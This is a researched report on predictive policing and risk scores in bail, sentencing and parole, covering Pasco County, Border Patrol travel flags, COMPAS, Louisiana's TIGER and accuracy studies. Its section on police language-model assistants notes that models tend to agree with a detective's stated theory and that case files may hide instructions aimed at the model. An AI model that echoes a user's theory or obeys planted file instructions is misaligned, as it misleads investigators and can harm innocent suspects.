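From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored residents on their police records, counting arrests even where prosecutors had dropped the charges. Analysts picked "prolific offenders" from the high scorers, and deputies repeatedly went to their homes without a warrant or a particular crime to investigate. Deputies questioned relatives and wrote citations for long grass or missing house numbers. The Tampa Bay Times, which exposed the program in 2020, counted almost 1,000 targets in five years, at least a tenth of them under 18. The office also kept a separate list of children who might become offenders, based on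 school grades, attendance and child-welfare records.

The sheriff credited the program with reducing property crime, but the newspaper found similar falls in the large neighbouring jurisdictions. Violent crime rose in Pasco over the same period. Four residents sued in 2021. The sheriff's office settled in December 2024, after ending the program. It admitted violating the residents' constitutional rights and paid $105,000. The settlement concerned deputies' conduct at people's doors, which a more accurate score would not have made lawful.

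### Violence scores in the Netherlands and Britain

Dutch police used a violence-risk tool called RTI-G from 2015. It used a person's police record to calculate a score for future violence, and until 2017 certain ethnic origins counted towards that score. The police withdrew the tool in 2023 after questions from Follow the Money, an investigative news outlet.

Britain's Ministry of Justice has explored predicting murder. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents on the ministry's Homicide Prediction Project, later renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The project used records of at least 100,000 people, including data from Greater Manchester Police. Statewatch said these people included victims and others without convictions, which the ministry denied. The ministry said the project was for research only and promised a report. By its account, the project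 studied whether more data would improve existing probation scores, and no officers acted on the results.

### Focused deterrence

Pasco and Chicago both had lists of people but no good plan for dealing with them. Focused deterrence, which became known through a Boston program in the 1990s, begins with such a plan. Police, prosecutors and local figures such as clergy identify the groups behind most of a city's shootings and meet their members in person. They warn them that the next shooting will bring enforcement against the whole group, and offer help with jobs, treatment or housing to anyone who wants it. The members therefore know that they have been identified and what would make the police act.

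The evidence for this is much better than for any of the scoring programs. The R Street Institute cites a systematic review of two dozen evaluations, most of which found clear reductions in violence. The studies compared places or groups without assigning them at random, so other changes in those cities may explain part of the reductions.

This evidence does not extend to targets chosen by algorithm. Saunders and colleagues note that police and community members picked the targets by hand, and that nearly all the studies measured crime in the area without following the people warned. Chicago's pilot hardly tested algorithmic selection combined with warnings. In only one of the 22 districts, the commander and a charity representative visited people on the list with a warning letter and an offer of services. The department had extended the visits to every district by 2016, but by then they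 carried the threat of harsher charges.

A better model could still help decide whom to offer services. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained one on Chicago police records of almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people it ranked at highest risk, almost 13%, or about 65, were shot. Offering counselling or a job to the other 435 or so would do them little harm, but sending deputies to their homes every week would do them a good deal.

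### Drivers flagged by their travel

The US Border Patrol applies prediction to vehicles on a far larger scale. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, made the program public in November 2025. Cameras, some of them hidden in traffic barrels, photograph number plates. Software extracts the plate number and location from each image, and an algorithm compares the vehicle's movements with what the agency considers normal. It may flag a car for making a short trip to the border region and back, or for taking a back road that avoids a checkpoint. An agent reviews the flag and may ask local police to stop the car.

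The local officer then finds a traffic violation. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because they wall off the real reason from the driver and often from the court. If the paperwork mentions only speeding, the court may never consider whether a travel pattern can by itself supply reasonable suspicion, the legal threshold for a stop.

In 2022 agents noticed that Alek Schott, from Houston, had driven to a Texas town near the border, stayed overnight and driven back. He had been at a business meeting. A sheriff's deputy stopped him, saying he had drifted out of his lane, but dashcam footage later showed he had not, according to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025). Officers called a drug dog, searched the truck and found nothing. In February 2025 police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a delivery driver, at the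 Border Patrol's request. They found no contraband but arrested him over several thousand dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the employer estimates he spent $20,000 on lawyers.

Nobody outside the agency knows how often the flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the program had an 85% success rate in finding contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for, but that figure describes only his own selections. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. After the search found nothing, the deputy who stopped Schott remarked at the roadside that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers took him to be describing the department's searches in general.

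The 85% claim would require a very low rate of false flags if smugglers are rare. Suppose one driver in 10,000 on a road is smuggling, and the system flags 80% of smugglers. Among a million drivers, that is 80 correct flags. For 85% of all flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about 14 of the remaining 999,900 drivers. An experienced agent who acts on a few flags on a known smuggling route might still have a high success rate, because smugglers are more common there and he discards the weak cases. His success rate would then be weak evidence of the algorithm's accuracy.

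Because of secrecy, researchers can't reliably tell from court files which stops began with a flag. Former officials said the agency had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its cameras. The deputy in Schott's case testified that he usually writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in a report to cover a federal tip. If the search finds nothing and the driver is released, there may be no court file at all.

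In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams also analyze financial records. Journalists have identified these teams in the Spokane sector, on the Canadian border, and the Laredo sector, on the Mexican border. The agency would not say whether the other 18 sectors have them.

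The one stop described in detail took place in Montana in May 2026. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, a Border Patrol analyst found "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" in Kyle Olson's records and also reviewed his criminal history. The analyst passed this to a state patrol sergeant, who stopped Olson for an obstructed number plate. Officers charged him with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute it. The stop led to drugs, but neither this case nor Schott's shows how often such analysis is right or wrong.

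It is also unclear how much of this work a machine does. The published account describes an analyst searching databases, and the agency calls the work "intelligence-informed analysis", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*. The claim that an algorithm picked out Olson is an inference from the unit's name. The agency has refused to say how it obtained the financial records. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* treats this refusal as the central problem, because the answer would show whether the agency broke privacy law.

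Local departments may soon be able to generate such flags themselves. Stanley (2025), of the American Civil Liberties Union, reported that Flock, whose license plate readers feed a national database, had begun offering police an analysis of which vehicles move suspiciously.

### The Dutch iTrechter

Dutch police use an algorithm called iTrechter to check data from sensors, including number-plate cameras, against profiles of criminal behaviour. A match is called a "hit". *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), part of the yearly review of ministries by the Algemene Rekenkamer (Dutch Court of Audit), examined the use of iTrechter by a team that works on main transport routes such as motorways. Officers on the team decide from experience which hits to pursue. A hit alone does not entitle them to use police powers; they must first observe other suspicious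 behaviour.

A public prosecutor must approve every profile before use, and none may run for more than a year. Officers and the people who build the profiles discuss them often and correct mistakes quickly. Auditors tested 48 risks and concluded that the police controlled most of them well or partly.

The police had never carried out the data-protection impact assessment that the law requires for processing on this scale. They had not properly justified the data they used for some profiles, and their approval procedure did not cover indirect discrimination, where a pattern that looks neutral mostly catches one group. The software is so old that it could fail beyond repair, and the police have been planning to replace it for five years. They also could not show the auditors that all the supporting systems were secure.

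The Dutch police are in little better position than the Border Patrol to judge how accurate their profiles are. The team did not record the outcomes of its hits, so the Algemene Rekenkamer could not establish how many hits officers had followed up or how many of those had led to anything. The outcomes of other profiles were monitored. Officers refined the team's profiles from experience, but without recorded outcomes they could not know how many innocent drivers a profile flagged for each offender.

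### Linking crimes and ranking suspects

In investigations, police use predictions to find leads on crimes that have already happened. New York police have used a tool called Patternizr since 2016 to compare a new burglary, robbery or theft with earlier ones. It compares each pair of crimes by location, time, method, property taken and the suspect's description, excluding race and sex. A random forest, trained on about ten years of crime patterns that analysts had grouped by hand, then estimates whether the two crimes are part of the same pattern. The analyst receives a ranked list of possible matches and reads the reports.

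In the department's tests, the program rebuilt a third of old patterns completely and found part of the pattern in about 80% of cases. These tests measure how often the program agrees with analysts, who may have linked crimes wrongly or missed a pattern. The program is useful because an analyst can check a suggestion by reading two reports, so a bad one wastes only a few minutes. The danger is that police may arrest a man for one theft and treat the program's link as evidence that he committed five others.

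A ranking of people needs more care because someone always ranks first. A facial-recognition program will return a best match even if the offender is not in the database. Gizmodo describes two recent wrongful arrests in Florida that followed incorrect facial-recognition matches. One man spent 83 days in jail and lost his job. Police jailed the other despite evidence that he was hundreds of miles away at the time of the crime. Chicago's officers took a similar risk when they consulted the Strategic Subject List after a shooting, because people on the list were more likely to come under suspicion whether or not they had fired the shot.

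### Language-model assistants

Police also use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to handle the volume of material in a case. Axon's Draft One drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Avon and Somerset Police in England tested an AI tool called Söze on the evidence from 27 complex cases. It took about 30 hours to review material that the force estimated would take a person 81 years. This comparison doesn't measure how much the tool missed or misread.

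Investigators can, at least in principle, check an AI assistant's summary against the case file. It is harder to evaluate the assistant's agreement with a detective that the evidence points to a particular suspect. The detective chose what went into the file, perhaps with that suspect already in mind. Asking about the suspect reveals the detective's theory to the model, and language models tend to agree with views that users express. The file may also contain hidden instructions meant for the model.

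The assistant's agreement is weaker evidence the more often it would agree with a mistaken theory. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 50% chance that the suspect committed the crime. If the assistant would endorse a correct theory 95% of the time and a mistaken one 80% of the time, its agreement should raise the detective's confidence to only about 54%. Suppose instead that a witness who has never heard the theory would name the suspect 60% of the time if he was guilty and 2% of the time if he was not. If she names him, the detective's confidence should rise from 50% to about 97%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why detectives keep witnesses apart.

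Asking the assistant again, or asking a second model to read the same file, adds little because the new answer relies on the same selection of facts. A detective learns more by leaving their own theory out of the question and asking what evidence the file contains against each possible suspect. If the assistant points to a phone record that puts a suspect in another town, the detective can check that record with the phone company.

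## How do risk scores enter bail, sentencing and parole decisions?

After an arrest, the people who read risk scores have the power to keep someone locked up. How much a score affects their decision depends largely on the rule for using it. The score may be just one piece of information for a judge to consider. It may set a default, such as release without conditions, from which the judge can depart. Or it may determine the outcome, because the law forbids releasing anyone whose score is too high. In six years, Louisiana's prison system went from using one tool to inform its parole board to using it to determine who could be paroled.

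### A bail score, point by point

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for judges deciding soon after an arrest whether to release a defendant before trial. It separately estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court, that police will arrest him again, and that they will arrest him for a violent offence. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the project that supports courts using the tool, lists all the points used in scoring. Under the project's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff may count only adult records and charges that could lead to jail, and may not use anything the defendant says about himself.

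Suppose the fictional 23-year-old arrested for burglary is already awaiting trial for theft, has one misdemeanour conviction with a 60-day jail sentence, and missed a court date last year.

| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 or older | – | 0 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Theft charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
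| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed court date | 0 | – | – |
| Past jail sentence | – | 2 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Reported result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

If police had arrested him the day before his 23rd birthday, he would have received two more points, raising his new-arrest score to 6, the maximum. The manual uses his age on the date of arrest, not the date of the offence, so a faster investigation could have made him look riskier. The pending theft charge adds more to this score than anything else on his record, although no court has convicted him of it. Without that charge, his score would be 3 instead of 5. If prosecutors changed the burglary charge to robbery, he would get a violence flag, but his other two scores would stay the same.

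The judge receives all three results and the answer for each factor. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) forbids courts from combining the results into one score or calculating them by hand, because of the risk of human error.

According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, local officials must write a Release Conditions Matrix before adopting the tool. This grid matches scores to default conditions of release, which the points themselves don't specify. Two counties could give this man identical scores but recommend different conditions, and a judge in either county could depart from the recommendation.

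### COMPAS at sentencing

COMPAS scores are harder to work through because the tool's maker, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps secret the weights that set how much each factor counts. Staff complete a questionnaire of up to 130 or more items, using criminal records and an interview with the defendant about work, housing, friends and attitudes. Many of the answers feed separate scales of a person's needs, so the risk scores use far fewer answers than the form collects. Equivant has named the factors in its violence scale, which include current age, age at first arrest and past violence, but not their weights. By contrast, the developers of OxRec, a reoffending calculator adopted by the Dutch probation service, published their formula.

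The software adds up the weighted answers and compares the total with those of a reference group of offenders. It then reports a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is usually labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A score of 8 means that the person's total is higher than those of roughly 70 to 80% of the reference group, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. The same answers could produce a different score if the agency chose another reference group.

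COMPAS was built mainly for corrections staff, who use it to plan supervision and treatment. In some states, probation staff also include COMPAS scores in the report they prepare for the sentencing judge after conviction. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges may consider the score at sentencing as long as it is not decisive. The best-known dispute about COMPAS is whether its errors disproportionately affect Black defendants.

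A judge who sees a high risk score in a report may not know that the score was designed for a purpose other than sentencing. High risk can be a good reason to offer someone drug treatment, but it doesn't mean they deserve a longer sentence.

### PATTERN in federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Justice Department to create a risk and needs system for federal prisoners. *The First Step Act of 2018* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019) presents the system as a way to match each prisoner to suitable programmes. The risk part, called PATTERN, has separate point scales for men and women, and each sex has one scale for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. Youth, a long criminal record and breaking prison rules add points, while completing courses or drug treatment can remove them. Staff place each prisoner in a minimum, low, medium or high risk category and repeat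 the assessment during the sentence.

Eligible prisoners earn time credits by taking part in programmes, and can use them to move earlier to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. People in the minimum and low risk categories can normally use their credits, while others can ask the warden to approve an exception. Prisoners can improve their scores, but a young man with a long record may be unable to move down a category however many courses he takes.

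### How many false alarms is one missed offender worth?

The statistician Richard Berk and colleagues built the random forests that Pennsylvania's parole board uses. Each forest contains hundreds of decision trees, and each tree sorts past prisoners by a series of questions, such as whether they were under 25 or had more than three arrests. For a new case, each tree predicts an arrest for violence, an arrest for something else, or no arrest, and the most common prediction becomes the forecast. Board members receive the forecast with the rest of the file and can disagree with it.

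Berk's method requires officials to choose a cost ratio before the computer builds the model. If they consider releasing someone who then commits a violent crime five times as bad as labeling a harmless person high risk, the ratio is 5 to 1. The programmer can apply the ratio by giving each decision tree more examples of violent offenders, which makes the trees more likely to predict violent crime.

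If a model produces probabilities, officials using a ratio of R to 1 should label someone high risk when the probability of the crime is above 1/(1 + R). The threshold is 50% for a ratio of 1, about 17% for 5, and just under 5% for 20. Suppose a well-calibrated model assesses 1,000 prisoners and gives 400 of them a 3% risk, 300 an 8% risk, 200 a 20% risk, 80 a 40% risk and 20 a 60% risk. About 120 of the prisoners will offend.

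| Cost ratio | Labelled high risk | False alarms | Missed offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 20 | 8 | 108 |
| 5 to 1 | 300 | 216 | 36 |
| 20 to 1 | 600 | 492 | 12 |

Someone with a 20% risk is classed as high risk under the second ratio but not the first, although the prisoners and their probabilities are the same in every row. Every threshold implies such a ratio, even if nobody chose it deliberately. One advantage of Berk's approach is that officials must state their ratio, so other people can dispute it.

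### How Louisiana's TIGER became a bar to parole

Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University created TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) to work out which prisoners needed help. It grew out of a 2014 federal initiative to reduce prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that prisons would give the highest-risk people extensive counselling, therapy and job training. The federal grant record, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Award Information*, describes a tool that would assess risk, needs and "responsivity", which covers barriers to learning such as mental illness or a learning disability.

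Most of the inputs are fixed facts about the past:

- the person's crimes
- work history
- age at first arrest
- marijuana convictions
- previous parole revocations

None of them records what a prisoner has done in prison to change. That matters less for planning, since an old record can show that someone needs help, though not whether the help has worked.

The parole board began using TIGER in 2018. It replaced a 13-question tool with a reported accuracy of 62%, which the LSU sociologist Edward Shihadeh compared to a coin flip. According to LSU, he said almost everyone stayed in prison under the old tool, including people who posed little danger. LSU (2021) credited its work with helping to cut the prison population by almost a quarter in three years. But Louisiana had also widened parole eligibility in 2017, so TIGER's share of the reduction is unclear.

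At first a moderate score made parole harder to get without ruling it out. The statute in Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020) let two members of a three-person panel grant parole if the prisoner had a low-risk rating and met several other conditions. Anyone else who was eligible needed all three votes. Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) records that, from 1 August 2024, every prisoner needs a unanimous vote, a low-risk rating, completed courses and a clean disciplinary record. A moderate score therefore now rules out parole. The current statute, Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, refers to a validated instrument approved by the corrections secretary, but does not name TIGER or define "low".

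Two months before a parole hearing set for September 2024, the prison wrote to Calvin Alexander that his moderate TIGER risk score made him ineligible. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. His disciplinary record was clean, and he had trained in a trade, signed up for drug treatment and attended anger-management classes. His daughter had prepared a room for him. TIGER gives heavy weight to parole violations, and Alexander had broken the terms of an earlier parole, connected with a 1994 drug conviction, by drinking and staying out after curfew. Officials told him that he could do nothing to change the score.

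About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high risk ratings, though some were ineligible for parole anyway. Seven experts told ProPublica that no other state used scores to automatically exclude large numbers of prisoners from parole.

State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the law, said it would make the system more efficient, because hopeless applications were delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. The number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, according to its own reports. Governor Jeff Landry justified the law by arguing that early release insulted victims and sent dangerous people back to their neighbourhoods. State figures published in 2023 put five-year recidivism at 22.2% for people released on parole and 40.3% for those who served their full terms. These figures are evidence against his description of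 parole as a revolving door, but they don't prove that parole prevents crime, because the board chose whom to release and presumably favoured safer people.

### How much of the fall in releases is due to the score?

The board paroled 858 people in the two years before Landry took office in January 2024 and 185 in the two years after, a fall of 78%, according to ProPublica. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from 48% to about 26%. At the old rate, the board would have paroled about 343 people in those 714 hearings.

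TIGER can't directly explain that stricter treatment. After August 2024, prisoners who reached a hearing should already have had a low-risk rating, so refusals should have become less common if the board had kept its old standards. By then Landry had appointed five of the seven members, and one no vote could block a release. In July 2025 Tyrone Charles, 53, asked for parole after three decades in prison for armed robbery. Two members of his panel voted to release him and one voted against, so he stayed in prison. The board's executive director, Francis Abbott, attributed the change to the 2017 reforms, which he said had already released many nonviolent offenders and left harder cases.

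The parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between 1 August and 13 December 2024, or about 16 a month. Average releases had fallen from 32 a month in 2023 to six. The cancellations would explain at most about 16 of that monthly drop of 26, assuming every cancelled hearing would have ended in parole, and about eight at the board's earlier rate of granting parole. The scores' full effect may be larger, because the count leaves out prisoners whose rating stopped them from getting a hearing date.

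Other new rules also reduced the number of hearings. Prisoners must now avoid major disciplinary offences for 36 months instead of 12, and many wait longer to reapply after a refusal. The same laws abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed their crime after 1 August 2024, but few of them would have served long enough to apply yet.

The legislature kept the low-risk condition in 2026. Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) shows that lawmakers tidied the parole rules for juvenile offenders but left the condition in place. Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 245* (2026) amended the main parole statute, but only its provisions on notice and medical release. Parole Project, an advocacy group, welcomed several practical changes in its review of the session, *Advancing Reentry* (2026), but saw no broader change of direction. Legal scholars have suggested that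 the 2024 law unconstitutionally increases existing sentences, but no court appears to have ruled on the low-risk condition.

The cost of Louisiana's parole changes may put more pressure on the state than the courts have. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that the changes will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons. The governor's office has dismissed such concerns. The forecast covers the whole rollback of parole and does not separate out the cost of using the risk score.

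### Group statistics and individual punishment

Louisiana's parole board also illustrates why people wanted risk scores. The state assigns members to cases at random, yet two of them vote for release in only about 21% of cases, while the chair does so nearly twice as often, so a prisoner's chances depend partly on who sits on his panel. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* lists consistency among that tool's main benefits, and a correctly applied formula does give the same score to any two people with the same recorded facts. Anyone can also check a published formula against what happened later, which is much harder to do with a judge's impression of a defendant, particularly if the judge never wrote it down.

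Scores can also help people get released. A judge who sees only a serious charge may detain someone whose record suggests he would return to court, and Shihadeh made much the same argument for TIGER. In Berk's own evaluation in Pennsylvania, the forecasts did not change the overall parole rate, but they changed who was released, and rearrests fell. The project that promotes the PSA claims better results only when the tool is combined with other reforms, so the tool's own effect is hard to isolate.

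The usual objection to risk scores, like the one Gordon Allport made in 1942, is that a score describes a group rather than an individual. A tool may correctly predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend without identifying which 40. If the state keeps all 100 in prison, it holds 60 who would not have reoffended. Insofar as the objection is about what can be known of an individual, Bradford Hill's reply is that human judgment also draws on earlier cases.

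The moral objection is harder to answer, because punishment is supposed to respond to what a person did, and a longer sentence based on a score responds partly to what similar people did after their release. Some of the traits that make people similar are also matters of luck. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that counting past employment implies that poor people should be less eligible for parole than wealthier ones.

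This objection applies with different force at each stage. Bail decisions openly concern the future, and the defendant has not been convicted, so the state must justify detention before trial rather than the length of a punishment. For sentencing, the legal scholar Norval Morris proposed a compromise that lets judges consider risk only within upper and lower limits set by the crime. At the parole stage, removing the chance of early release makes the punishment harsher in practice if the judge had counted on it, even though defenders of parole scores can argue that a refusal adds nothing to the sentence imposed. ProPublica reports that Louisiana judges had usually assumed early release when they passed sentence.

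Even people who accept statistical prediction can object to Louisiana's rule, because a hearing can produce relevant new information that should change the prediction. In 2021 the board heard Alonzo Allen, who had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar record. His warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him, which it could not have done under the 2024 law. Nearly four years later he was sober, drove a truck full-time and had kept to the terms of his parole. One success doesn't show that his score was inaccurate, since many people with a moderate risk never reoffend.

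## How accurate are the scores, and are they equally accurate for every group?

Studies that compare risk scores with later arrests or convictions broadly agree on how well the scores rank people. Whether the scores are fair to both black and white defendants is much more disputed, partly because "equally accurate" can mean several conflicting things.

### The usual range

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies. AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developers among their authors. The LSI-R, the tool with the most studies, had AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use, had the highest pooled AUC, at 0.73.

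Small studies and those by a tool's own developers typically reported higher accuracy. For two of the 11 instruments in the review, only the developers had published a suitable test, and for another two nobody had. Most of the large independent studies also had methodological weaknesses. Many American ones, for example, counted new offences only in the state where the person had been released, so anyone who reoffended in another state was counted as not having reoffended.

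Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, a scale for people convicted of sexual offences. In one, the scale predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there actually were.

Other tools have similar results. *Assessing Risk Among Correctional Community Probation Populations* (Haarsma, Davenport and colleagues, 2020) lists median AUCs for 17 common instruments. The median is 0.67 for COMPAS and 0.66 for the Public Safety Assessment. The highest, 0.78, is for a specialised tool for predicting sexual violence.

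Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help decide on parole and prison conditions. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, June 2026) tested it on 1,881 people released in 2019, about 29% of whom went back to prison for a new crime within five years. RisCanvi classified 71.5% of the whole group correctly, almost exactly the same as predicting that nobody would go back, and it missed 84% of those who did.

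### Can untrained people predict as well?

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They used 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose scores and later arrests ProPublica had published. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and criminal record. Participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

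Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which by their count uses 137 inputs. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports a similar result from the same 1,000 cases, with an AUC of 0.72 for a formula that used only age and the number of previous adult crimes.

Eight researchers, four of them at the administrative office of the federal courts, replied in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argued that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. The descriptions contained almost nothing except known risk factors, whereas a real file is full of irrelevant and misleading detail. Participants learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do, and could earn a $5 bonus for exceeding 65% accuracy. The researchers also noted that COMPAS's small lead was statistically significant.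 Several of them had spent much of their careers developing or studying risk tools, but none had ties to COMPAS's maker.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants and four sets of cases. They randomly chose who received feedback and, in the two sets with fuller records, also varied whether participants saw five or 15 facts about a person. On the original cases, their results were much the same as Dressel and Farid's. Participants who received feedback were right 64% of the time, those who didn't were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

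The gap between COMPAS and the human participants widened when reoffending was rare. Only 11% of the Broward defendants had a new arrest for violence, and COMPAS classified 89% of all the defendants correctly. Participants classified 83% correctly with feedback and 60% without it, because they overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them the base rate. COMPAS was no more accurate than a prediction that nobody would be rearrested for violence, which would also have been correct for 89% of defendants.

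A ranking test avoids that problem. In one set of LSI-R cases, Lin and colleagues gave participants the longer descriptions and no feedback. The half of the group that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58% of the people who went back to prison, little better than chance. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the LSI-R and 80% when ranked by a formula the researchers fitted themselves. The extra facts in the longer descriptions improved the formula's ranking but hardly helped the participants.

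Researchers involved in the earlier study contested these results, according to Scientific American. Still, the experiments together suggest that people can match a formula when a few obvious facts provide most of the information, and do worse than it when the file is longer or the outcome rarer. The participants were online volunteers, so the experiments can't establish how judges compare. The replies also don't show that COMPAS's long questionnaire improves accuracy. Lin and colleagues' own formula, using the same five facts as the participants, reached 68% accuracy on the original cases, three percentage points more than COMPAS.

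### The Georgia forecasting contest

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice released records of more than 25,000 people paroled in Georgia between 2013 and 2015 and held an open competition, with prizes for the best forecasts of who would be arrested in each of the three years after release. Entrants trained their models on about 18,000 cases and made forecasts for the other 7,807 without seeing the outcomes. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) compares the winners with some deliberately crude models.

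The contest used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting an arrest as 1 and no arrest as 0. A forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49 if police arrest the person and 0.09 if they do not. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% for everyone scores 0.25.

| Forecast for the first year | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0.250 | 0.250 |
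| Average rate for all parolees | 0.215 | 0.196 |
| Average rate by age, race and sex | 0.210 | 0.190 |
| Best entry | 0.190 | 0.172 |

The best of 57 entries had about 10% less error than a table of averages by age, race and sex. The leading entries were so close that their rankings often depended on the fourth decimal place, according to *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions*, a post by Wheeler, a member of one winning team.

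Second-year forecasts beat the demographic averages by more, about 17%. For these forecasts, entrants also had data on each person's supervision, such as delinquency reports and programme attendance. But these figures were averages over all three years, so they included events from after the forecast period and would not have been available to a parole officer making the same forecast.

The contest also had a fairness prize, which reduced an entry's score if its false positive rates for black and white parolees differed. An entry counted as flagging someone only if it gave them a probability of at least 50%, so an entry that stayed below 50% for everyone had no false positives and no penalty. Wheeler's team deliberately biased its forecasts to compete for this prize and estimated that doing so worsened its Brier score by only 0.001 to 0.002.

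### Language models as forecasters

In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) gave the 1,000 Broward cases to the language models GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo. None was more accurate than the lay participants, and all three predicted reoffending too often. The best model nearly matched COMPAS, but only when the description included the defendant's race.

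The models' answers also changed for reasons that had nothing to do with the defendant. Adding a photograph improved accuracy, but Mallari and colleagues believe this happened because the models behave differently when a prompt includes any image, whatever it shows. An instruction not to discriminate could sharply reduce the number of people the models predicted would reoffend.

In *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026), language models played prosecutor, defence lawyer and judge in a seven-turn debate about whether a young offender would be arrested again within three years. The seven models whose results the paper lists were right 68% to 76% of the time. Always answering "no" would have done about as well, since 72% of the young people had no new arrest. The best conventional model on the same data had an AUC of only 0.66.

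*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that the recorded variables explained little of the variation in defendants' recidivism, and that a language model's predictions, which could draw on general knowledge about crime, explained no more.

Most of the models in the first two studies are small, and all are several generations old. A current model might predict more accurately from a long case file. Improvement is less likely with the Broward descriptions, because a few lines about age, charge and record contain little information to reason about.

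### Do the available facts set a limit?

Suppose half of a group have a 60% chance of a new arrest and the other half a 30% chance, and nothing on file distinguishes people within each half. A model that assigned everyone the correct risk would have an AUC of only about 0.65, and its best yes-or-no predictions would be right 65% of the time. These figures are close to those for COMPAS, even though nobody could improve the imaginary model without new information.

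Haarsma and colleagues describe a "glass ceiling" of this kind, which they attribute to the fact that most tools use similar questions. They instead tested their own product, a set of tablet games measuring traits such as impulsivity, aggression and attention, on 730 people in Houston, most of them on probation. Combined with age, sex and type of offence, the game results gave an AUC of 0.70. That is respectable for a half-hour test that doesn't use criminal history, but it does not exceed the ceiling.

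Evidence from a low-security correctional facility is more encouraging. Ordinary records there had little predictive value, but *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) found that measures a language model derived from residents' written exchanges could be a powerful predictor. The gain came from using new text. However, residents who know that their messages affect a risk score may stop writing honestly.

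More complicated formulas have helped less. In *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018) trained a neural network on the Broward data and reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for COMPAS. A later formula using only age and adult record also reached 0.72, though on a different sample of defendants.

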